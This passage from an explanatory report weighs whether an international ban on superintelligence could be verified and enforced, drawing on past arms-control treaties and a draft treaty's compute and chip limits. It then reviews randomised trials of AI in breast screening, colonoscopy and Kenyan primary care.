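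Each side's belief about the other matters just as much. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Chinese government is racing to build superintelligence, whatever Chinese companies announce, and they blame American technology firms for much of the talk of a race. They also note that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China, which a government in an all-out race would not do. If each government overestimates the other's determination to race, both could race when they would have preferred to stop.

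### How earlier bans fared

Hinton was arguing from history when he contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, which he called only good for blowing things up. On One Decision, he mentioned an exception, an attempt to use atomic bombs for fracking in Colorado, and said it had not worked out too well. Six earlier cases of restraint show how much a technology's usefulness has mattered.

| Restraint | Usefulness of what was banned | Substitutes | Visibility of breaches | Did it hold? |
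|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Low | Other weapons | Very low | No, the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | High for security | Protection by an ally | Fairly high | Mostly |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Low to moderate | Other weapons | Moderate | Mostly |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | High | Yes, within a few years | High | Yes, with one large breach |
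| Bans on human reproductive cloning | Low | Other fertility treatment | Moderate | Apparently |
| Asilomar pause, 1974–75 | High but unproven | Other experiments | Low | Yes, for seven months |

The Biological Weapons Convention suggests that a weapon's usefulness alone doesn't determine whether states will keep to a ban. Germs are unreliable weapons, and vaccines and medical research stayed legal, so states gave up little. But the convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft it and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. An anthrax leak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who later moved to the United States, said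 he had believed that the Americans were cheating too. Cooperation in a stag hunt fails through this kind of suspicion, and the Soviet case is McBride and Thierer's best evidence.

Nuclear technology fits Hinton's contrast imperfectly, because the uranium and know-how that go into bombs also serve power stations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on that overlap. States without nuclear weapons renounced them and accepted inspections in return for a right to peaceful nuclear technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. Of these, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it. But the treaty let the other five, which already had the bomb, keep it in exchange for a vague promise to disarm. A worldwide ban on frontier AI would require the most from the United States and China, which are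 in the position those five were in.

The Chemical Weapons Convention permits or bans uses of toxic chemicals according to their purpose. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths in the First World War, and factories now use large amounts of it to make plastics. The treaty allows this, but governments must declare relevant plants and admit inspectors. By 2023 the members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Syria nevertheless used sarin and chlorine after joining, and Britain accuses Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018. Still, the ban has made chemical weapons rare without harming the chemical industry.

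In the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which people used every day in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, because the chemicals were destroying the ozone layer. Chemical companies could develop substitutes, richer countries paid for poorer ones to switch, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Every member state of the United Nations eventually joined. Anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air, but no comparable instrument can detect an AI training run from another continent. In 2018, scientists noticed that emissions of one CFC were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell again.

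Disputes about scope can prevent a treaty, as happened with human reproductive cloning. Negotiations at the United Nations failed because some states wanted to ban all cloning of human embryos and others wanted to allow it for medical research. In 2005 the UN adopted a non-binding declaration instead. Dozens of countries have their own bans, and no birth of a cloned child has been confirmed, but there was little demand for cloned children to begin with.

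Biologists arranged the Asilomar pause themselves. In 1974 a group of them asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. Researchers complied until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the pause with safety rules. The field was small then, and nobody was yet earning money from it. Genetic engineering later produced insulin and other medicines.

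### Whether great usefulness rules out a lasting ban

These six cases are famous, and there may be many more that few people remember. In an essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog, the researcher Matthijs Maas argues that dangerous weapons states chose not to build are remembered less than those they built. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered, most of which they abandoned. Other unbuilt weapons include nuclear-powered aircraft and a ten-gigaton bomb. It is often hard to tell whether governments held back out of caution or because they thought a project would not work.

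Maas does not expect restraint to be easy with AI. Restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and yielded no profitable products along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. The first two conditions clearly do not apply to AI.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* looks at technologies that would have been very valuable. Reflecting sunlight away from the Earth could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of the cost, but opposition from scientists and activists has largely prevented even research on it. Trials that deliberately infected volunteers might have brought Covid vaccines more than a month sooner. Many countries have blocked nuclear power or made it much more expensive, sometimes at a cost of tens of billions of dollars a year.

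Societies do forgo enormous benefits, often without a treaty. AI Impacts' main doubt about its own examples of this is that the benefits would have gone to the public, so the people who could have pursued the technology had less to gain. AI companies, by contrast, expect to keep much of the value they create. AI Impacts adds that partial success may not be enough, because a single AI system might endanger the whole world, whereas two nuclear power stations are roughly twice as dangerous as one.

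Countries have therefore maintained lasting bans on the dangerous part of a very useful technology, in chemistry for almost 30 years and in nuclear energy for more than 50. In both cases, inspectors can look for particular materials and the plants that process them, and most members either had no such weapons or no longer needed them. No treaty has yet made the leading powers stop advancing a general-purpose technology that was making them richer and stronger, which supports Hinton's forecast about a ban on all AI. A ban on superintelligence is closer to the chemical weapons treaty, because doctors, teachers and engineers could keep the AI they use. However, many developers expect the greatest benefits of AI to come from the systems this ban would forbid, and nobody expected comparable benefits from nerve gas.

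## Whether a worldwide ban could be checked and enforced

The specialised chip is AI's nearest equivalent to the materials and plants that chemical and nuclear inspectors look for. Hinton objected on One Decision that inspectors would need access to every server. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025, details how inspectors might manage with less. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, and think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe in time. Because they want a ban to be workable, their claims are worth comparing with those of researchers who are not proposing one.

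### The limits in the draft

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. The draft limits compute rather than capabilities because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training a new model with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
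| Training a new model with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only at declared, monitored sites |
| Research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train | Monitored or banned |

People could keep using existing models, and the coalition's technical body could permit larger training runs for purposes such as medical technology. Otherwise, the draft's limit is low enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times what the draft would allow.

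An H100 is an Nvidia chip, and an H100-equivalent is any hardware that calculates equally fast. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. The chip limit and the training limits fit together through a simple formula:

time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × top speed × share of top speed achieved)

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format. Scher and colleagues assume that a developer achieves half of this, which they call realistic but optimistic. At that rate, sixteen chips perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years.

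The owner of one small cluster would therefore need a long time to break the ban. However, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), another MIRI study, finds that the 16-chip limit alone doesn't enforce the 10²⁴ threshold, because a developer could combine several undeclared clusters. It proposes stricter rules for registering hardware.

### Finding the chips

New chips would be relatively easy to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories produce all the main processors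 for AI chips. Inspectors could register each chip at these factories and follow it to a declared site. China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well.

Existing chips are harder to find. One H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, and a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city. Power lines, cooling equipment and waste heat make such a site detectable. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably detect sites down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could probably find sites of that size, are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and expect difficulty below 100.

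Koopmanschap and Barten also use Epoch AI's count of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI has identified the data centres that house 15 percent of them and the companies that own 78 percent. Of the about 4.5 million chips not matched to those companies, some are in China and some have smaller or unknown owners. Governments could locate more than 15 percent, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, while a government can also demand sales records and electricity data, question technicians and search buildings. But Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and those chips will be missing from many official records.

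At the speed the draft assumes, 5,000 hidden chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days. In a year they would reach 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twice the 6.6 × 10²⁵ that Rahman gives for GPT-5, based on an Epoch AI estimate. A site with 5,000 chips is half the size of the smallest that satellites reliably detect. Satellites alone therefore could not check this treaty, and much of the checking would depend on paperwork and informants.

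After comparing eight proposals for AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls. They think tracking new chips and supervising declared ones would stay feasible for longer. They point out that inspectors who track every new chip need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years, so a hidden stock would shrink unless its owner found a new source of chips.

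### Checking what the chips do

Hinton's objection is mainly about this step, since counting chips shows little about what they are used for. An inspector who could read everything on a server would learn trade and military secrets, but some ways of checking reveal less.

The simplest method is to switch the chips off, because an idle chip is doing no work that an inspection could reveal. The draft requires this wherever inspectors cannot check a chip's use. For working chips, inspectors mainly need to distinguish training from running finished models. In a large training run, chips continually exchange updates to the model's weights, whereas a group of chips that answers users' questions sends little data to other groups. Inspectors could therefore install slow connections between groups, which would let each group serve users but prevent the groups from training a large model together.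 Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code.

The operator could also declare every job the chips have done. Inspectors would then compare the list with the site's power use and repeat a sample of the jobs on a small set of computers that both governments trust. If the results match and the declared jobs account for all the hours the chips were running, the operator had no time left for a secret training run. The trusted computers could report only whether the results matched, without disclosing the model or the data.

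Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mainly from RAND, examine methods of verification but do not argue for a halt. They describe six layers of checking, each of which could verify compliance on its own if fully developed. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. They found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect that states could get round the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. The human layers could start much sooner, although nobody knows how well they would work against loyal staff. The paper deals with projects that use thousands of chips for months, so its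 cautiously optimistic findings do not apply to clusters of 16 chips.

For the next few years, checking would mean sending inspectors to sites in person. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspection can often replace technology that isn't ready. Relying on inspection makes an early treaty possible but also more intrusive than a later one. Under the draft treaty, anyone who trains a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must let inspectors examine all the code and data, which is close to the access Hinton thought states would refuse. Military and intelligence sites could have lighter checks, which would protect their secrets but also give governments an obvious place to cheat.

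Rivals have accepted partial inspection before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of designated former missile plants for 13 years. They weighed large vehicles leaving the plants and X-rayed some, but did not go inside the plants. This worked because a missile is big enough to detect as it leaves. Inspectors outside a data centre could measure its electricity use and data traffic, but those measurements would give only clues about what the chips are doing.

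### The shrinking threshold

A fixed limit on compute weakens as researchers find more efficient ways to train models. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ ÷ 3ⁿ FLOP after n years.

| Years from now | Compute for a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today | Time on 16 H100s | Compute needed today to match a 10²⁴ model of that year |
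|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |

After five years, someone could train a model that is forbidden today in three days, on hardware that needs no registration. The run would be legal because it would use less than 10²² FLOP. An approved run just under 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that would take nearly four times GPT-5's estimated training compute to train today.

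The coalition could compensate by lowering its limits every year, but the 16-chip limit would have to fall to a single chip after about two and a half years and to less than a tenth of a chip after five. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and consider it morally undesirable.

The threefold figure is uncertain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. It also cites a critic who thinks the true gain may be about a tenth of that, or twofold a year. At the twofold rate, the compute needed would fall 32-fold in five years instead of 243-fold. The threshold would last longer but would still lose its effect over time. Progress can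 also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design used in today's language models, may have cut the compute needed by a factor of seven by itself. A similar discovery during a halt could make the limits ineffective with little warning.

### Why the draft restricts research

If cheaper training makes the thresholds ineffective, a lasting halt has to slow the research that makes training cheaper. The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose models, on training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate models, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

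Scher (2026) guesses in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that criminalizing such work would cut the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. Most researchers and investors obey the law, and few would risk prison for a better training method. If progress slowed in the same proportion, five years at a tenth of today's pace would make training only 1.7 times cheaper. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because a few good researchers produce many of the important ideas. Still, even a ban that people often broke could keep the thresholds useful for years longer.

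Research is much harder to observe than training. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers limited to eight H100s could still have developed half of them. Under the draft, anyone could own 16 H100s without telling the inspectors. Barnett helped write the draft, which makes the finding more credible because it suggests that compliance would be hard to check.

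Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a secret researcher would eventually want a large computing cluster, and inspectors would be watching most of those. It would also help inspectors that few people can advance frontier AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, although tens of thousands of others have relevant skills.

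Scher's 2026 catalogue lists 28 measures, which fall into four groups. A few of them prevent violations instead of detecting them.

| Purpose | Number | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding secret projects | 8 | Rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, interviews, sting operations | Loyal or frightened staff |
| Supervising known AI organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code | Work done elsewhere |
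| Checking declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training code for new methods, scanning what models are working on | Undeclared chips |
| Keeping dangerous tools from spreading | 3 | Securing models that can do AI research | Theft by states |

Some of these measures have good precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Reviewing training code might be particularly useful, because it could catch a secret discovery when someone tried to apply it on a large monitored cluster. Scher does not claim that these measures would be enough, and is unsure how easily countries could check compliance with restrictions on research.

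Automated AI research makes a ban harder to check and enforce. A secret project now needs both chips and rare human experts, who may reveal it. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a project may need only chips and a copy of a capable model, leaving fewer people who could expose it. On the other hand, inspectors could monitor AI systems doing research far more closely than human researchers without violating anyone's privacy. But they could do this only on chips they know about, which is why Scher regards secret data centres as the most difficult challenge.

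The timing of a treaty matters. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so people could safely keep running them. If released models can do a large part of the research needed to create superintelligence, a treaty would also have to control what people use them for, which would require much closer monitoring than a limit on training does.

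### Secret projects and scattered training

A government can hide chips more easily than a company can, because it can order the police to help. The Soviet germ weapons programme showed that even a very large project can stay secret for years.

The draft relies on foreign intelligence services, whistleblowers and surprise visits, known as challenge inspections. Once the coalition's executive council approved an inspection, the host state would have 24 hours to open the site. The council would at first consist of the United States and China and could act only by consensus, so each of the two countries that matter most could block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter on paper because it gives states no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but no member has ever requested one.

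How much this gap matters depends on how sure governments need to be that others are complying. In the two-state game, when the danger was 20 percent, a state needed only 44 percent confidence in its rival. Checks that made cheating risky could provide that much confidence without catching every hidden cluster. The draft sets a higher standard because it rests on the belief that a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. By that standard, even a small chance of an undetected project is alarming, though it would be compared with the danger of having no treaty.

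Some critics think controlling chips will stop being useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to monitor AI through its hardware, cites reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents. It also cites the critic Mueller, who argues that AI compute is just distributed computing, so controlling it would require unrealistic control over computing in general. The review warns that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if methods for training across distant computers keep improving.

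Supporters of the draft can reply that scattered chips still come from a few factories, and that the draft would restrict research into this way of training. That reply is persuasive for the newest chips, which inspectors could track from the factory. It is weaker for the millions already sold, and it assumes that the research restrictions would be effective.

### Surveillance and leaked secrets

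Several of the proposed measures would be dangerous under an authoritarian government and unwelcome in a democracy. They include tracking where researchers work, monitoring software on their computers, and lie detector tests, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse such tools to repress political opposition or suppress legitimate research. Baker and colleagues have similar worries about concentrating information and power. They recommend monitoring only large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any use of a device that can also shut chips down.

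Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a far greater risk of tyranny, because a controllable superintelligence could give between one and ten people unrivalled power. This answer is somewhat at odds with their view that developers are unlikely to be able to control a superintelligence soon. A better argument for their plan is that it would concentrate surveillance on a limited number of researchers and data centres. If research continued freely, training would eventually become so cheap that governments would have to either monitor everyone's computers or give up the ban.

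Inspections could also leak secrets, because foreign inspectors might learn a company's methods and remember them after going home, even though the draft forbids them to remove any data. Scher and colleagues accept this as a drawback of their plan. A leak would do less damage than it does today if nobody could legally use the stolen methods to train a stronger model, but the methods would still be valuable to a secret project.

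### Enforcement and the length of a halt

As an incentive, the draft would let members keep and buy AI chips as long as they accepted monitoring, while states outside the coalition could buy neither chips nor the machines that make them. If a state kept developing forbidden AI, members could impose sanctions and visa bans, then use cyberattacks, seize chips and, as a last resort, launch military strikes on data centres.

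The paper cites attacks on nuclear programmes as precedents. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to wreck Iranian centrifuges, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. These cases show that powerful states sometimes use force against weaker ones to stop a dangerous technology, but they are poor guides to what would happen if the United States or China broke the treaty. Under the draft, members should not treat a justified strike as a provocation, but a nuclear power under attack might well ignore that rule.

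A state could also leave openly. It would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable all its large clusters, but a government leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply. Because the draft lets chips keep running, such a state could start a large training run quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay it by a decade or more, but the world would then lose much of the AI it already uses. Scher and colleagues mention, but did not include in the draft, a compromise in which the United States and China could each permanently shut down the other's clusters.

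All of this gets harder the longer a ban lasts. The authors think a halt might have to continue for decades, until researchers have shown over many years that they can give AI acceptable aims. They believe five years could reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough. Over 20 years, even a tenth of today's rate of progress in training methods would cut the cost of training a given model to a ninth. The coalition would therefore have to keep lowering its limits, even as people forgot why it had imposed them.

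### The missing political will

Scher and colleagues say that governments do not yet have the will to sign such an agreement. They judged that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence in mid-2025 to stop. In the talk on the treaty, Scher pointed out that far more money is at stake than in the ban on CFCs. The CFC market was worth about $10 billion when governments agreed to phase the chemicals out, while investors valued Nvidia alone at $4 trillion. Annual trade and a company's value are different measures, but the gap is still large.

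The draft therefore includes a gradual route. The two governments would begin with a joint declaration and work on ways to check compliance before agreeing on any limits. They would then notify each other of large training runs in advance, test inspections on a small scale, and later adopt binding limits. Each step would require little of either side and give both some evidence of whether the next could work.

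A slow start could make a ban harder to check. Scher and colleagues doubt that any state has a large secret AI data centre yet, but they expect this could change as governments recognise what superintelligence would mean for their security. The fear that might finally lead governments to sign a treaty could also lead them to hide chips.

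## What AI has delivered in health care and education

Hinton's premise 3 is that people would lose too much under a ban, and the first benefits he lists are in health care and education. Researchers have now tested AI on patients and students in randomised trials, which are better evidence than forecasts or a model's medical exam scores. Some trials used specialised models, each built for one job such as reading X-rays. Others used general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots and that most proposed bans target.

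### Breast cancer screening

Some of the best evidence comes from MASAI, a trial in Sweden's public breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms (breast X-rays) read in one of two ways. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination. In the other group, a specialised program highlighted suspicious areas and scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* reports that the program's developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 mammograms.

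*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. The table also includes detection rates from an earlier analysis of the same women, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis.

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
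| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44 percent fewer readings to do. The second row matters most for safety, because cancers that appear between screenings are often ones that radiologists missed. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support if they could rule out a rise of more than 20 percent in such cancers. They observed a fall of 12 percent, with a margin of error from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise. AI support therefore passed the test, but the trial did not establish that it reduces these cancers.

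It is less clear how much the extra detection helped the women. Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. Most of the extra cancers would probably have caused no symptoms for at least two years. It is good to find the ones that would have become dangerous later, but others might never have done any harm, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thinks the benefit is probably real, because most of the additional tumours were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But Sánchez points out that none of the MASAI analyses measured unnecessary diagnoses or deaths from breast cancer.

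Clinics have begun to use AI in routine breast cancer screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes its use in Germany, and the European panel cites two nonrandomized studies in which detection rose by 17 and 18 percent. The Swedish program was already available in 2021, so its success does not show that patients need further frontier AI development.

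### Colonoscopy and doctors' skills

AI can also help doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that may turn into cancer. During a colonoscopy, a specialised program analyses the video and marks possible growths on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a combined analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients. Doctors using AI found at least one adenoma in 44.7 percent of patients, compared with 36.7 percent without it.

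Results in everyday use have been less consistent. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried such a program for three months, saw no improvement and stopped using it. In 2025 the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against these programs, because the evidence on whether they prevent cancer or deaths was so weak.

A Polish study raised a different worry, that using AI might make doctors worse at finding adenomas without it. Four centres introduced AI in late 2021 but continued to do some colonoscopies without it. The study compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before AI arrived with 648 from the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 percent of the earlier group and 22.4 percent of the later one. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the drop.

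Other factors might explain why doctors missed more growths. Zhou notes that the two groups of patients differed in sex and in use of sedation. The researchers adjusted for such differences but may have missed others, and they did not report how long doctors spent looking. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, nearly doubled after the program was introduced. Tired or hurried doctors could have missed more growths. Osmani also doubts that people with about 27 years of experience would lose a skill within three months.

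A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 followed doctors for longer. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again.

| Doctors | Unassisted detection before AI | Detection with AI | Unassisted detection after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
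| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | not part of this comparison | 22.4% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it and made no significant difference to the experienced ones. After adjusting for the mix of patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that neither group performed significantly better or worse after having the AI than before. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, discusses a third study, in which Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years and found no decline in their unassisted work. Some of those researchers had helped develop the AI.

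The later studies make a large, general loss of skill unlikely, but they don't quite refute the Polish one. The Norwegian figures include only growths of at least 5 millimetres, while the Polish figures include adenomas of any size. In Poland the number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, did not fall, so doctors may have been missing small growths that the Norwegian figures exclude. Any loss of skill would hurt patients mainly when AI became unavailable, for example after a cyberattack. A ban that withdrew existing medical AI would have the same effect, though few current proposals would do that.

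### A general-purpose model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer with three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit. A green mark means the model found no problem, and a yellow one comes with advice. The officer must read a red alert before continuing but can then ignore it.

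In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups over 39,849 visits. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits. By their ratings, the AI group made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. When Penda called patients about a week later, 3.8 percent of those in the AI group and 4.3 percent of those in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

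OpenAI paid for this study and chose the physicians who rated the records, and its staff helped write the paper. The raters saw only what clinicians had written down. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can therefore raise such ratings more than it improves care.

Penda had already greatly improved its care without AI. In 2019 and 2020 it introduced fixed reminders for common conditions, along with other efforts to improve quality. Within 12 months, the share of care that followed national guidelines rose from 40 percent to more than 90 percent. The reminders covered few conditions, so Penda later tried a language model, but the earlier improvement suggests that some gains from clinic software don't require advanced AI.

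*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a stricter trial that followed between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to an AI group or a comparison group, and enrolled 9,691 patients. They measured how often treatment failed within 14 days, for instance because the patient died or still had symptoms. It failed for 102 patients (2.2 percent) in the AI group and 94 (2.0 percent) in the comparison group.

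Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the same result as a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Both descriptions come from the trial. The 23 percent is the reduction in the odds of failure after adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians. The researchers adjusted because they had randomised clinicians, not patients, and the groups were unbalanced at some clinics. At the busiest one, clinicians in the AI group saw 1,088 patients and those in the other group saw 401. The margin of error runs from a 45 percent reduction in the odds to an 8 percent increase, so the tool may have helped modestly or not at all.

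Treatment rarely fails in primary care, which makes a modest benefit hard to detect. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect one, about 14 times as many as this trial had. Michigan Public also described a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold until the tool prompted the clinician to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. A few cases like this could matter a great deal to the families without changing the average for 9,691 patients.

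Agweyu and colleagues found that AI improved the records again. A panel of Kenyan family physicians was more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group. But the tool made no clear difference to whether patients with fever got the right antibiotics, or to the treatment of high blood pressure and malnutrition.

One reason for the weak effect may be that clinicians often did not act on the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice from red alerts and rated 92 percent definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20 percent of these cases and partly in 57 percent. In the earlier study, errors fell further once managers started coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with colleagues. The randomised trial added no such incentives, so it is a better guide to what happens when a clinic simply installs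 such a tool.

The tool cost four cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient. Mateen is working to bring it to other health systems. Penda's clinics are private, urban and unusually well organised, so the effect may differ elsewhere. It could be larger because there is more to improve, or smaller because many clinics lack the electronic records the tool depends on.

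### When people consult a chatbot

A model can answer correctly without improving its user's decisions. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, in which doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

Having doctors trust the model more would be a risky remedy, as other studies in Sánchez's review show. Doctors reading scans became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion, and even physicians trained to use AI followed its bad advice. A widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed poorly when outsiders tested it on new patients. How much doctors gain from AI depends on how well they can tell when it is right, and nobody has yet shown a reliable way to teach this.

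Researchers led by the University of Oxford ran a randomised trial in which people used AI to decide what to do about medical symptoms. The AI users made no better decisions than people who used other methods, such as an ordinary internet search, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026).

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models by the standards of late 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which should help anyone who follows their advice. But a better model would not by itself ensure that doctors benefit, because GPT-4 already far outperformed the doctors in the diagnosis trial and they still gained almost nothing from using it.

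### Drugs designed with AI

People often expect the largest benefits from AI in drug discovery. The clearest example with results from patients is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills. Existing drugs can slow the disease but not reverse it. Insilico Medicine used one specialised AI system to choose the target protein, TNIK, and another to design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* puts the time from finding the target to choosing a drug candidate at roughly 18 months.

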